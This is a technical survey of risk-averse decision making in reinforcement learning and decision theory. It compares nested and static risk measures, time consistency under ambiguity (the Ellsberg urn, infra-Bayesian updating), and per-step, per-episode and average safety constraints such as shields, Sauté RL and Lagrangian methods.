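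Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian also looked for the nested measure closest to a given static one. The tightest coherent upper bound comes from the rectangular extension of the adversary's set, the same construction that replaces a coupled set in robust MDPs. Coherent measures satisfy four standard axioms, including that doubling every cost doubles the risk. For CVaR, this bound uses stricter risk levels at later steps instead of repeating the 5% level. The best lower bound is closer to the static value in two-step problems but harder to compute in longer ones. For general risk measures, finding how far a bound can be from the static value is NP-hard.

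### How to compute each one

Nested risk needs only a small change to ordinary dynamic programming. The update in state x is

V_t(x) ← min over a of { r(x, a) + ρ( V_{t+1}(next state) ) }

where r is the immediate cost and ρ replaces the usual average over next states. The agent needs no extra memory, since some policy that depends only on the current state and step is optimal.

Learning from samples is harder, because one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of an average but not of most risk measures. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, avoid this problem with "mini-batch" measures. One of these is the expected value of the highest cost among N randomly drawn next states. With N = 2, a standard normal cost has a risk of 0.56, so the nested risk of the 100 costs falls from 206 to 56.

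Ruszczyński and Zhang bound the regret, which is the total excess risk over K learning episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithms, the bound is of order d^(3/2)·H·N^(H−1)·√K, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode, and N is the largest factor by which each step can raise the probability of a bad next state. These factors multiply along the episode, so the bound grows exponentially with H. With N = 2, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies it by about 2,000. Exponential growth is unavoidable for at least one common risk measure, so learning with nested risk can take very many episodes even when planning with it is easy.

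For static CVaR, the starting point is a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[ max(Z − τ, 0) ] / α }

The best threshold τ is the value at risk. For any fixed τ, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total exceeds τ. This amount depends on the costs so far, so Bäuerle and Ott (2011) added the running total to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. An outer search then finds the best τ. If each of 100 steps costs a whole number from 0 to 10, the running total can take up to 1,001 values, and the program may need that many copies of each state.

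The formula also implies that an agent minimising static CVaR is, oddly, not always risk-averse. If the running total is so low that no action could push it past τ, every action is equally good, and the agent has no reason to avoid further costs. If the total has already passed τ and costs are never negative, the agent minimises the average remaining cost and ignores its spread.

Static risk also needs a definite end to the episode. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A static measure with a fixed end ignores everything after it, and one with no end would require unlimited memory. They object to nested measures because time consistency would prevent later observations from changing how risky one option is relative to another. This second argument is weaker, because nested risk depends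 on the current state and so can change as observations arrive. Time consistency only restricts how the rankings after different observations relate to the ranking before them.

### A faulty shortcut

Since the running total can take so many values, Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to store the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. At each step, their method lets the adversary divide its budget among the next states, and it finds the best action for each state and risk level. Several later algorithms used the same method, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

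Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher is better, and a risk level of 50%. The episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 60% and loses 50 otherwise. With the gamble, the worst half of episodes consists of the 20% of all episodes that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, and it averages −14. With the safe action, the worst half all pay 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the program's answer is 4.

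The program gives the wrong answer because it reverses the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then reweights the outcomes. In the program, the adversary reweights the states first and the agent responds. If the adversary gives state 1 a weight of 60%, both actions there are worth 0 and the total is 0.4 × 10 = 4. No choice of weights brings the value below 4. A smaller weight on state 1 gives the agent more from state 2, and a larger one makes the gamble attractive because the adversary can then add less weight to its bad outcome. At 60% the two actions tie, so the program may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

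The method gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the stored risk level. Godbout and Durand show that when a policy depends on the risk level, the value it computes is never below the true CVaR of the return, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also give an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

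As Hau and colleagues point out, methods that store the running total are unaffected. A similar shortcut works for value at risk, because the program maximises over both the policy and the division of the risk level, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the answer.

### The entropic exception

For one family of measures, the choice between static and nested risk makes no difference. The entropic risk of a cost Z is

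ρ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[ exp(θZ) ]

where a larger θ means more caution. If we apply the measure to the later steps and then to the earlier ones, the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm. What remains is an average of conditional averages, which equals the overall average, so the nested and static values are the same.

Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under standard conditions, entropic risk measures are the only ones that are time consistent and depend only on the distribution of outcomes. The family approaches the plain average as θ goes to zero and the worst case as θ grows. Only these two limits are also coherent, as Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. Entropic risk with any other θ is not coherent, because doubling every loss can more than double the risk.

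This makes θ hard to choose. For the 100 independent normal costs, the entropic risk is 50θ, so θ = 0.413 matches the static CVaR of 20.6. With 10,000 such costs, the same θ gives 2,063, while the static CVaR rises only to 206. The right θ therefore depends on the length of the task, and also on the units of cost. With discounting, the θ that applies to the remaining costs shrinks at each step, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state.

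CVaR and entropic risk are vulnerable to an opponent who can tamper with the data. Shapiro and Li prove that a tiny probability of a sufficiently extreme cost can move CVaR by any amount, while value at risk barely changes. If an opponent replaces one of 1,000 ordinary records with a fabricated cost of 10,000, the estimated CVaR at 5% rises by about 200. The entropic risk with θ = 0.413 rises to more than 9,900, because the exponential gives the extreme record almost all the weight.

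### Experiments with static and per-step risk

Moghimi and Ku tested static spectral measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Their algorithm adds the running total and the current discount to the state and alternates between improving the policy and updating the equivalent of the threshold τ. Each round improves a lower bound on the objective, though the algorithm may not reach the best policy.

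They compared it with a method that chooses each action by the CVaR of the remaining return and resets the risk level at every step. This is not true nested risk, since the method still learns the ordinary distribution of returns, and its policies are optimal for neither kind of measure. The results for a simulated lunar lander in wind were as follows, with higher scores better:

| Training objective | Average score | Average of the worst 20% |
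|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Worst 20%, level reset at each step | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| Worst 20%, static | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half average, half worst 20%, static | 31.7 | −2.9 |

The mixed objective did better on the worst 20% of episodes than training on the worst 20% alone. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to "blindness to success", meaning that an agent that learns only from its bad episodes ignores useful information in the good ones. But the results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations from 9 to 32, so the ranking is uncertain.

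The results were steadier on a simulated trading task. When the target was the worst 50% of outcomes, the static method averaged 0.27 on them and the per-step method averaged 0.14. When the target was the worst 20%, the per-step method did slightly better on them (−0.17 against −0.21) but had a lower overall average (0.40 against 0.56). Resetting the level lowered the average return somewhat here but did not make the agent reckless.

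Language models are another application, with each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. At each token, the modified method, Ra-DPO, applies a risk measure to how far the trained model has moved from a reference model. It then adds up the results over the answer.

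After a correction for answer length, the better of two Ra-DPO variants won 55.7% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while DPO won 44.7%. The closest variant of TDPO, an earlier method that also works token by token but uses plain averages, won 52.2%. Most of the 11-point gain over DPO may therefore come from working token by token, and only about 3.5 points from the risk measure. The trained models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues name two different models as the opponent, so the differences between methods are more informative than the win rates.

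They prefer nested risk partly because a static measure can require a policy that depends on the history. This is a weak reason in language generation, where the state is the whole text so far and already contains the history. Static risk may therefore be a practical alternative, but the experiments did not test it.

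## Keeping to a cautious plan as information arrives

An agent that evaluates its worst case once, over a whole episode or policy, may want to abandon its plan partway through, as the agent that gave up its gamble in state B did. Static CVaR can cause the same kind of reversal, but nested CVaR avoids it. A decision rule is time consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best when the later steps are due. Economists usually call this dynamic consistency, and they have long disagreed about whether a cautious agent should have it and what the agent should give up to get it.

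### The maxmin rule

The standard cautious rule in decision theory comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, a paper of 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions over what might happen. It values an act f, meaning an option whose payoff depends on what happens, at

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ]

where u is the utility of the payoff, and it chooses the act with the highest V. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. The payoffs below are already in units of utility.

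Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which set it apart from expected utility. Under the first, mixing each of two acts with the same sure payoff must not change which one the agent prefers, whereas expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third act. Under the second, if two acts are equally good, tossing a coin between them must be at least as good as either. The agent can therefore value a hedge, which combines acts that do badly under different distributions.

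### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg proposed the best-known test case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet pays 1 if it covers the ball's colour. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the many experiments that followed.

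The maxmin rule gives both preferences if C contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in C. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1.

| Bet | Worth beforehand | Worth after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
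| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the news, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. After the news, yellow balls no longer make up for a shortage of black ones, and the worst case for black is an urn with no black balls. An agent holding "black or yellow" therefore wants to switch to red.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, explain why most other ways of updating cannot solve the problem either. The best plan is to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice in both cases, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must break one of the plans. For example, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that made the news most probable, which here means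 60 black balls. Black is then worth 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent still bets on black when yellow pays 1 but abandons its plan to bet on red when yellow pays 0.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes this as a general trade-off. Consequentialism means judging each later choice only by what can still happen. A theory can combine consequentialism with time consistency only if it restricts which attitudes to unknown odds an agent may have.

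### Charging for the switch

An opponent who knows the agent's rule can profit from the reversal. Suppose the agent starts with a bet on "red or yellow".

1. Before the news, the opponent offers to exchange this bet for "black or yellow" for a fee of 0.3. The exchange raises the bet's value from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent accepts.
2. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the opponent offers to exchange black for red for another 0.3. This raises the value from 0 to 1/3, so the agent accepts again.

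| Ball | Payoff from keeping the first bet | Payoff after the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.4 |
| Black | 0 | −0.6 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.7 |

The agent ends up winning on the same colours as before, but has paid 0.3 or 0.6 in fees. This is a sure loss compared with keeping the first bet, although the agent can still come out ahead overall. The opponent needs no information about the urn to cause this loss.

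The early fee is needed to make the agent worse off in all three cases. If the opponent charges only for the later switch, the agent is worse off in two cases but loses nothing when the ball is yellow. The news also has to arrive between the trades, and the agent must fail to foresee its own switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a similar example to argue that such naive behaviour cannot be rational, and Siniscalchi agrees.

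### Holding to the original policy

The simplest response is to choose a policy at the start and carry it out. The agent bets on "black or yellow", ignores the new information and refuses the second trade. Over many draws from the same urn, it wins two thirds of its bets whatever the mix of black and yellow. An agent that switches to red whenever the ball is not yellow may win only one third.

Critics object that the committed agent lets a prize it can no longer win affect its choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with an example about sunk costs. With numbers adjusted to this urn, the agent can pay S to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 1. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, bets on red or black. Without the payment, its best plan is red, worth 1/3. With the payment, its best plan is black, worth 2/3 − S. If S is below 1/3, it therefore pays and bets on black.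 Otherwise it keeps its money and bets on red, even though the two situations differ by then only in money already spent.

Siniscalchi answers that the cost has no direct effect on the later choice. An agent that had the yellow prize for free would also bet on black, and an agent that never had it would bet on red. This answers the charge of honouring sunk costs, but the choice still depends on a prize the agent can no longer win. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent wants to guarantee, because the yellow prize affects how well the policy does across all draws but not how this draw will end.

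### Foreseeing the switch

An agent that cannot bind itself to a plan can still predict what it will do, and choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Robert Strotz described this approach in the 1950s. Such an agent refuses the opponent's first trade because it knows that it would otherwise pay twice and end up with its original bet.

But the same foresight can make the agent want to avoid information. If it must bet before hearing whether the ball is yellow, it can choose "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3. If it bets afterwards, it knows it will pick red, so the prospect is worth only 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to hear, and an opponent who controls the announcement could charge it for withholding the news.

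Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this should embarrass a rational agent, as it would a statistician who refused to look at free data. They accept that people commit themselves in games, where a commitment can influence an opponent, and against cravings, which people can't reason away. A model of uncertainty is different because the agent made it and can change it.

Siniscalchi replies that the early bet provides commitment as well as ignorance, and that the agent is paying for the commitment. Information would never hurt an agent that could commit in advance to a plan for using it, since the agent could plan to ignore it. Siniscalchi also changes the example so that the news is useful. Without the news, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", worth 1/3, or on black, worth 0. With the news, it can plan to take black if the ball is not yellow and the yellow prize if it is, which is worth 2/3.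 An agent that can commit therefore gains 1/3 from the news, while one that cannot will switch to red when it learns that the ball is not yellow, and gain nothing. In an example with four colours, the information keeps some of its value even without commitment.

"Aversion to information" is therefore a misleading name for this behaviour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's other point is harder to answer. Siniscalchi asks theorists to accept whatever preferences survive a person's reflection, which makes sense for an economist describing people. But someone still choosing a decision rule has no such preferences to respect, and may reasonably prefer a rule that won't later tempt them to abandon their plan.

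The two sides also disagree about why people choose as they do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people misapply a habit that works well when an opponent can shift the odds, as when buying a used car. Siniscalchi doubts that this could explain results from so many countries and age groups, and notes that some experiments tried to control for it. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories do not make Ellsberg's choices rational, but he argues that a rational agent should aim for robustness and that robust choices may legitimately depend on the context.

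### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in C. The most cautious version of their method works as follows:

1. Find the best plan before the news.
2. When the news arrives, find the distributions in C under which the planned choice is still the best one available.
3. Find the lowest value that the planned choice has under any of these distributions after updating.
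4. Keep every distribution in C that gives the planned choice at least this value, and drop the others.

If yellow pays 1, the plan is to bet on black. Black is the better bet when the urn has at least 30 black balls, so the agent drops every distribution with fewer. Black is then worth 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If yellow pays 0, the plan is to bet on red, so the agent keeps only the distributions with at most 30 black balls. Red is then worth 1/2 and black 0.

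The agent thus draws opposite conclusions about the same urn from the same information. In these two problems, it could avoid this by assuming that there are exactly 30 black balls in both. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this solution fails if we add a suitable third option. In this urn, the option could pay 0.55 if the ball is red or black, and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. Adding it changes neither plan, but to keep to both plans, the agent must now consider black at least 55% likely in one problem and red at least 55% likely in the other.

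Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent is bending its beliefs to justify a decision it has already made. The agent also has to work out the plan first, and the method doesn't help with that. A Bayesian can wait for the news and solve only the branch that occurs, which may be exponentially less work. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that are easy to implement, but they still require the original plan or the full list of options.

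Siniscalchi defends the method as internally coherent but shares some of these doubts. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls, at most 30 black balls, and the rest are yellow. If yellow pays 1, an agent that planned to bet on black keeps only the distribution with exactly 30 black balls, so it acts as if it knew the odds. If yellow pays 0, the same agent keeps every distribution. Most theorists think that whether the odds are unknown depends on the agent's information, but the agent has the same information in both cases.

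Similarly, Shapiro and Li take a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal. This is a reason not to give consistency too much weight, because a theorist who is free to choose the later standard to suit the plan can make many different plans consistent.

### Making the set rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, restrict the set of distributions instead. Their condition, rectangularity, is the same idea as for transition models. If the agent takes the probability of the news from one distribution in the set and the probabilities after the news from another, the combination must also be in the set. They prove that, under standard axioms, maxmin preferences are time consistent and ignore outcomes that are no longer possible if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates every distribution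 in it by Bayes' rule.

The set for Ellsberg's urn does not meet this condition. The chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1. Combining them freely gives red any probability from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

| Bet | Worth with the original set | Worth with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
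| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The 0 comes from assuming an urn with no yellow balls before the news and an urn with no black balls after it. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never wants to switch, but it no longer has the preference that the maxmin rule was supposed to explain. That preference also disappears when the agent knows more about the urn. In Epstein and Schneider's version, the urn has between 15 and 45 balls of the colour that corresponds to black. The rectangular set lowers "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9, while "red or yellow" stays at 1/2.

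A value of 0 would be right if an opponent could swap a black ball for a red one after the announcement, but it is too cautious by 2/3 if nobody touches the urn.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the problem with the urn, but argue that rectangular sets are natural in many other settings. Suppose a price rises or falls by 1 each day, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is between 45% and 55%. If that chance may differ from day to day, every combination of daily chances is possible, and the rectangular set describes the agent's knowledge correctly. Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the models that an agent considers possible from the larger set that represents its preferences. On this view, the agent does not believe that red might have a probability of 1/9. This distinction makes the larger set easier to interpret, but does not recover the lost value.

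Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the announcement were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular and nothing would be lost. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover ordinary news such as "not yellow". In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a similar condition for a rule that weighs the distributions instead of taking the worst one, so the difficulty is not limited to the maxmin rule.

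### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision making that keeps a single worst case for the whole policy and changes what the agent remembers after an observation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Their main motive was that guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is unlikely when the world is more complicated than the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe a few regularities and leave the rest unspecified.

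Each member of the set consists of weights on the possible outcomes, which need not add up to 1, and an offset, which is a fixed amount of utility. The value of an act is the lowest total, over all members, of its weighted payoff plus the offset. When news arrives, the agent updates every member in the same way:

1. It removes the weights on outcomes that can no longer happen, and leaves the other weights as they are.
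2. It adds to the offset what its plan would have earned on the removed outcomes, multiplied by their weights.
3. It shifts and rescales all the values together, which does not affect their order.

In the urn, let y be the probability of yellow, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After "not yellow", each member has a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of 2/3 − y on black, and an offset of y times the prize on yellow. Before any rescaling, the values are as follows:

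| Prize on yellow | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min of (1/3 + y) = 1/3 | min of (2/3 − y + y) = 2/3 |
| 0 | min of 1/3 = 1/3 | min of (2/3 − y) = 0 |

These four values are the same as before the news, so the agent keeps to its plan in both problems without dropping any distribution. It also refuses the opponent's second trade.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that the offset distinguishes the theory from ordinary sets of probability distributions. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that if an agent's updated beliefs have to be a set of probability distributions, no updating method can always preserve the order of all the options that agree with the plan elsewhere. At most, the planned choice stays optimal. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this limit and preserves the whole order because the offsets carry the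 extra information.

The objection about prizes that are out of reach still applies to the theory, since the offset records exactly those prizes. Kosoy and Appel see this as an advantage and connect it to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The practical drawback is that the agent has to know what its plan would have earned in branches that did not occur, which can be a lot of work in a long task.

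### Learning against a worst-case standard

Kosoy and Appel have also studied how well such an agent can learn. Their measure is regret, the shortfall in total reward over N rounds:

regret = N × V* − total expected reward

Here V* is the highest worst-case value that any policy has under the true hypothesis. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a bandit problem in which each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and nature may pick a different member of the set in every round. The paper gives an algorithm with a regret bound for some families of hypotheses. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds N, the average reward eventually reaches at least V*, or comes as close to it as we like.

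For example, suppose that someone refills Ellsberg's urn before every round, always with 30 red balls, and the agent has to discover that this number is fixed. V* is 2/3, because a bet on "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time whatever the mix of those two colors. If regret grows more slowly than N, the long-run average is at least 2/3, even if the person refilling the urn has seen all the earlier bets.

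An agent can meet the guarantee and still fail to take advantage of a harmless world. If the other 60 balls are always yellow, "red or yellow" wins every time. An agent that earns 2/3 per round has no regret by this measure, but earns 1/3 less per round than the best fixed bet in hindsight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that competing with the worst-case value is easier than competing with the best choice in hindsight, although the agent also has to learn the set of distributions.

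*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to tasks with many steps. In one family of hypotheses, each state has a recommended action at each step. The hypothesis guarantees only that, after this action, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least some constant. It places no constraint on what follows other actions, so an agent can benefit from a few regularities without a full model of its world. These hypotheses are rectangular, so this example does not test the advantage that infra-Bayesian updating has in Ellsberg's urn.

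## Safety constraints per step, per episode and on average

A low estimate of value combines gains and harms in one number, so a large enough reward can outweigh a harm. A safety constraint limits harm separately, so the agent maximises its expected return only among policies whose harm stays within the limit. The designer must choose whether the limit applies to each step, each episode or the average over episodes.

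### Four kinds of limit

Suppose every step has a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, which measures harm separately from the reward.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ b at every step, with certainty |
| Episode | Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d in every episode, with certainty |
| Chance | The probability that an episode contains a failure is at most δ |
| Average | E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d |

An MDP with the last kind of limit is the classic constrained MDP, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the standard reference. The limits differ a lot in what they allow, even when the numbers seem to match. In a task of 100 steps, a step limit of 0.01, an episode limit of 1 and an average limit of 1 all permit a total cost of 1:

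| Behaviour | Step | Episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 0.01 at every step | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A cost of 1 at one step and 0 elsewhere | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The step limit can be overcautious because it forbids brief peaks that do no harm. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone, which may briefly use a lot of power but must not drain its battery. The average limit can be too lax because it guarantees only that a cost of 100 or more occurs in at most 1% of episodes, which is too weak a guarantee if such a cost means a crash.

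### Converting one limit into another

Some of these limits are special cases of others. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven forms of constraint and prove which can be converted into others. For example, a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is an average limit in which each visit counts as 1.

The most useful conversion turns an episode limit d into a step limit equal to the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. An episode stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that point. This requires that costs are never negative, since otherwise an episode could exceed d partway through and still end within it.

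Wachi and colleagues convert the average limit in the same way, into a limit on the expected cost of each step. Here the threshold is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. A fixed list of thresholds would not work. Suppose an agent may incur an expected cost of 1 at the first step or at the second, but not at both. Fixed thresholds that allow either choice must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow both, for a total expected cost of 2.

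A limit on the chance of any unsafe step can be converted only approximately into a limit on an average. Limiting the average number of unsafe steps is a safe substitute, but it rules out some policies that the chance limit would allow.

### Dividing a chance of failure among the steps

If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of failure, the episode fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the episode's chance of failure to at most 1%, designers usually rely on Boole's inequality: the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If they divide the 1% equally, each step may have at most a 0.01% chance of failure.

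This is only slightly too cautious if the steps are independent, since the true chance of failure over the episode is 0.995%. It is more cautious when failures occur together. If one hidden fault makes all 100 steps fail at once, a 0.01% chance per step is also a 0.01% chance per episode, a hundredth of what the designer was willing to accept. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that the method ignores correlations and so becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. A planner that checks a drone for collisions ten times as often must add up ten times as many terms, although the flight is no more dangerous.

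Adding up the probability of failure at each step counts a failed episode once for every unsafe step. If every failed episode spends ten steps in an unsafe area, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps lets only 0.1% of episodes fail. An exact method can avoid this by recording in the state whether the episode has already failed, so that only the first failure counts. In a numerical example in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), exact planning achieved a better trade-off between cost and safety than planning based on Boole's inequality.

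Designers can reduce the overcaution without an exact method by giving the steps unequal shares of the permitted risk. Ono and Williams proposed this in 2008 and called it risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the permitted risk as a resource and divides it among the steps to minimize the plan's cost function.

Suppose 98 of a vehicle's 100 steps cross open ground and two pass close to a wall. The error in its position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. With equal shares of 0.01%, the vehicle must plan to stay 37 cm from the wall. But a collision on open ground is very unlikely, so those steps can take smaller shares. If the 98 steps split 0.02% between them and the two steps near the wall get 0.49% each, the vehicle can plan to pass 26 cm from the wall. The total is still 1%, so the guarantee for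 the episode is the same, but the vehicle may fit through a gap that was too narrow before. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies the same constraint on the sum but chooses the shares while the controller is running.

### A shield at every step

A shield is a program that stands between the agent and the world and blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

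1. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" or "for at least three seconds". They also write an abstraction of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action but not how likely it is.
2. They treat the task as a game in which the environment may pick any outcome on the list. The winning states are those from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
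3. At each step, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before the valve can close. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, since 3 could drain after it closes. The shield therefore checks one action at a time, but each check accounts for what could happen in later steps.

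Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if a violation would then have a positive probability, even one as small as one in a billion, in some environment that fits the abstraction. The game's environment has the same power as nature with an (s,a)-rectangular set, so this kind of shield can be just as overcautious. Shields based on probabilities can accept small risks, but software for them is scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Tempest as the only known tool available for building shields for probabilistic environments.

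The guarantee also depends on the abstraction. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the tank can overflow even with the shield in place.

Even a correct shield can prevent the agent from doing its task. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields on policies learned from fixed datasets. Shielding significantly improved the average of the worst 1% of outcomes and was particularly effective when data were scarce. But in a benchmark where many actions could eventually lead to a trap, the shielded policy avoided every unsafe state and never reached the goal.

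### A budget for each episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce an episode limit by adding the remaining budget to the state, much as planners for static CVaR add the running total. (The name comes from "safety augmented".) The budget z starts at d and changes at each step by

zₜ₊₁ = ( zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, so z is simply what is left. The agent gets its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step after z falls below zero. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the altered task.

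If the penalty were infinite, every policy with a finite loss would keep all its episodes within the budget, and the best such policy would be optimal under the episode limit. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate. In one test, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems in training.

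An agent that sees its remaining budget can take risks early and become more careful as the budget runs down. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget from an agent in a double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, it left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Including the budget in the state also lets one policy work for many budget limits, if it is trained with random starting budgets.

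The double-pendulum task was designed to show how a limit on average cost can fail. Methods with such a limit learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to stay safe when starting from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost of single episodes varied widely. In a simpler pendulum task, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within the limit in every test episode, while every method with an average limit exceeded it in some episodes. In a more complex robot environment, however, a few Sauté episodes exceeded the limit and average performance was lower.

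Once the agent has used up the budget, it receives the same penalty at every later step whatever it does, so in an episode of fixed length it has no reason to limit further harm. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

### A price on average cost

For an average limit, the usual method puts a price λ on cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, the agent looks for the policy and price that solve

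max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

A primal-dual algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. It improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc.
2. It raises λ if C(π) is above d and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero.

The combined reward is an ordinary reward, so existing algorithms can handle the first update. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason average limits are popular. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds an approximate safety constraint to each policy update instead of gradually adjusting a penalty weight. It keeps each update small because the approximation is accurate only near the current policy.

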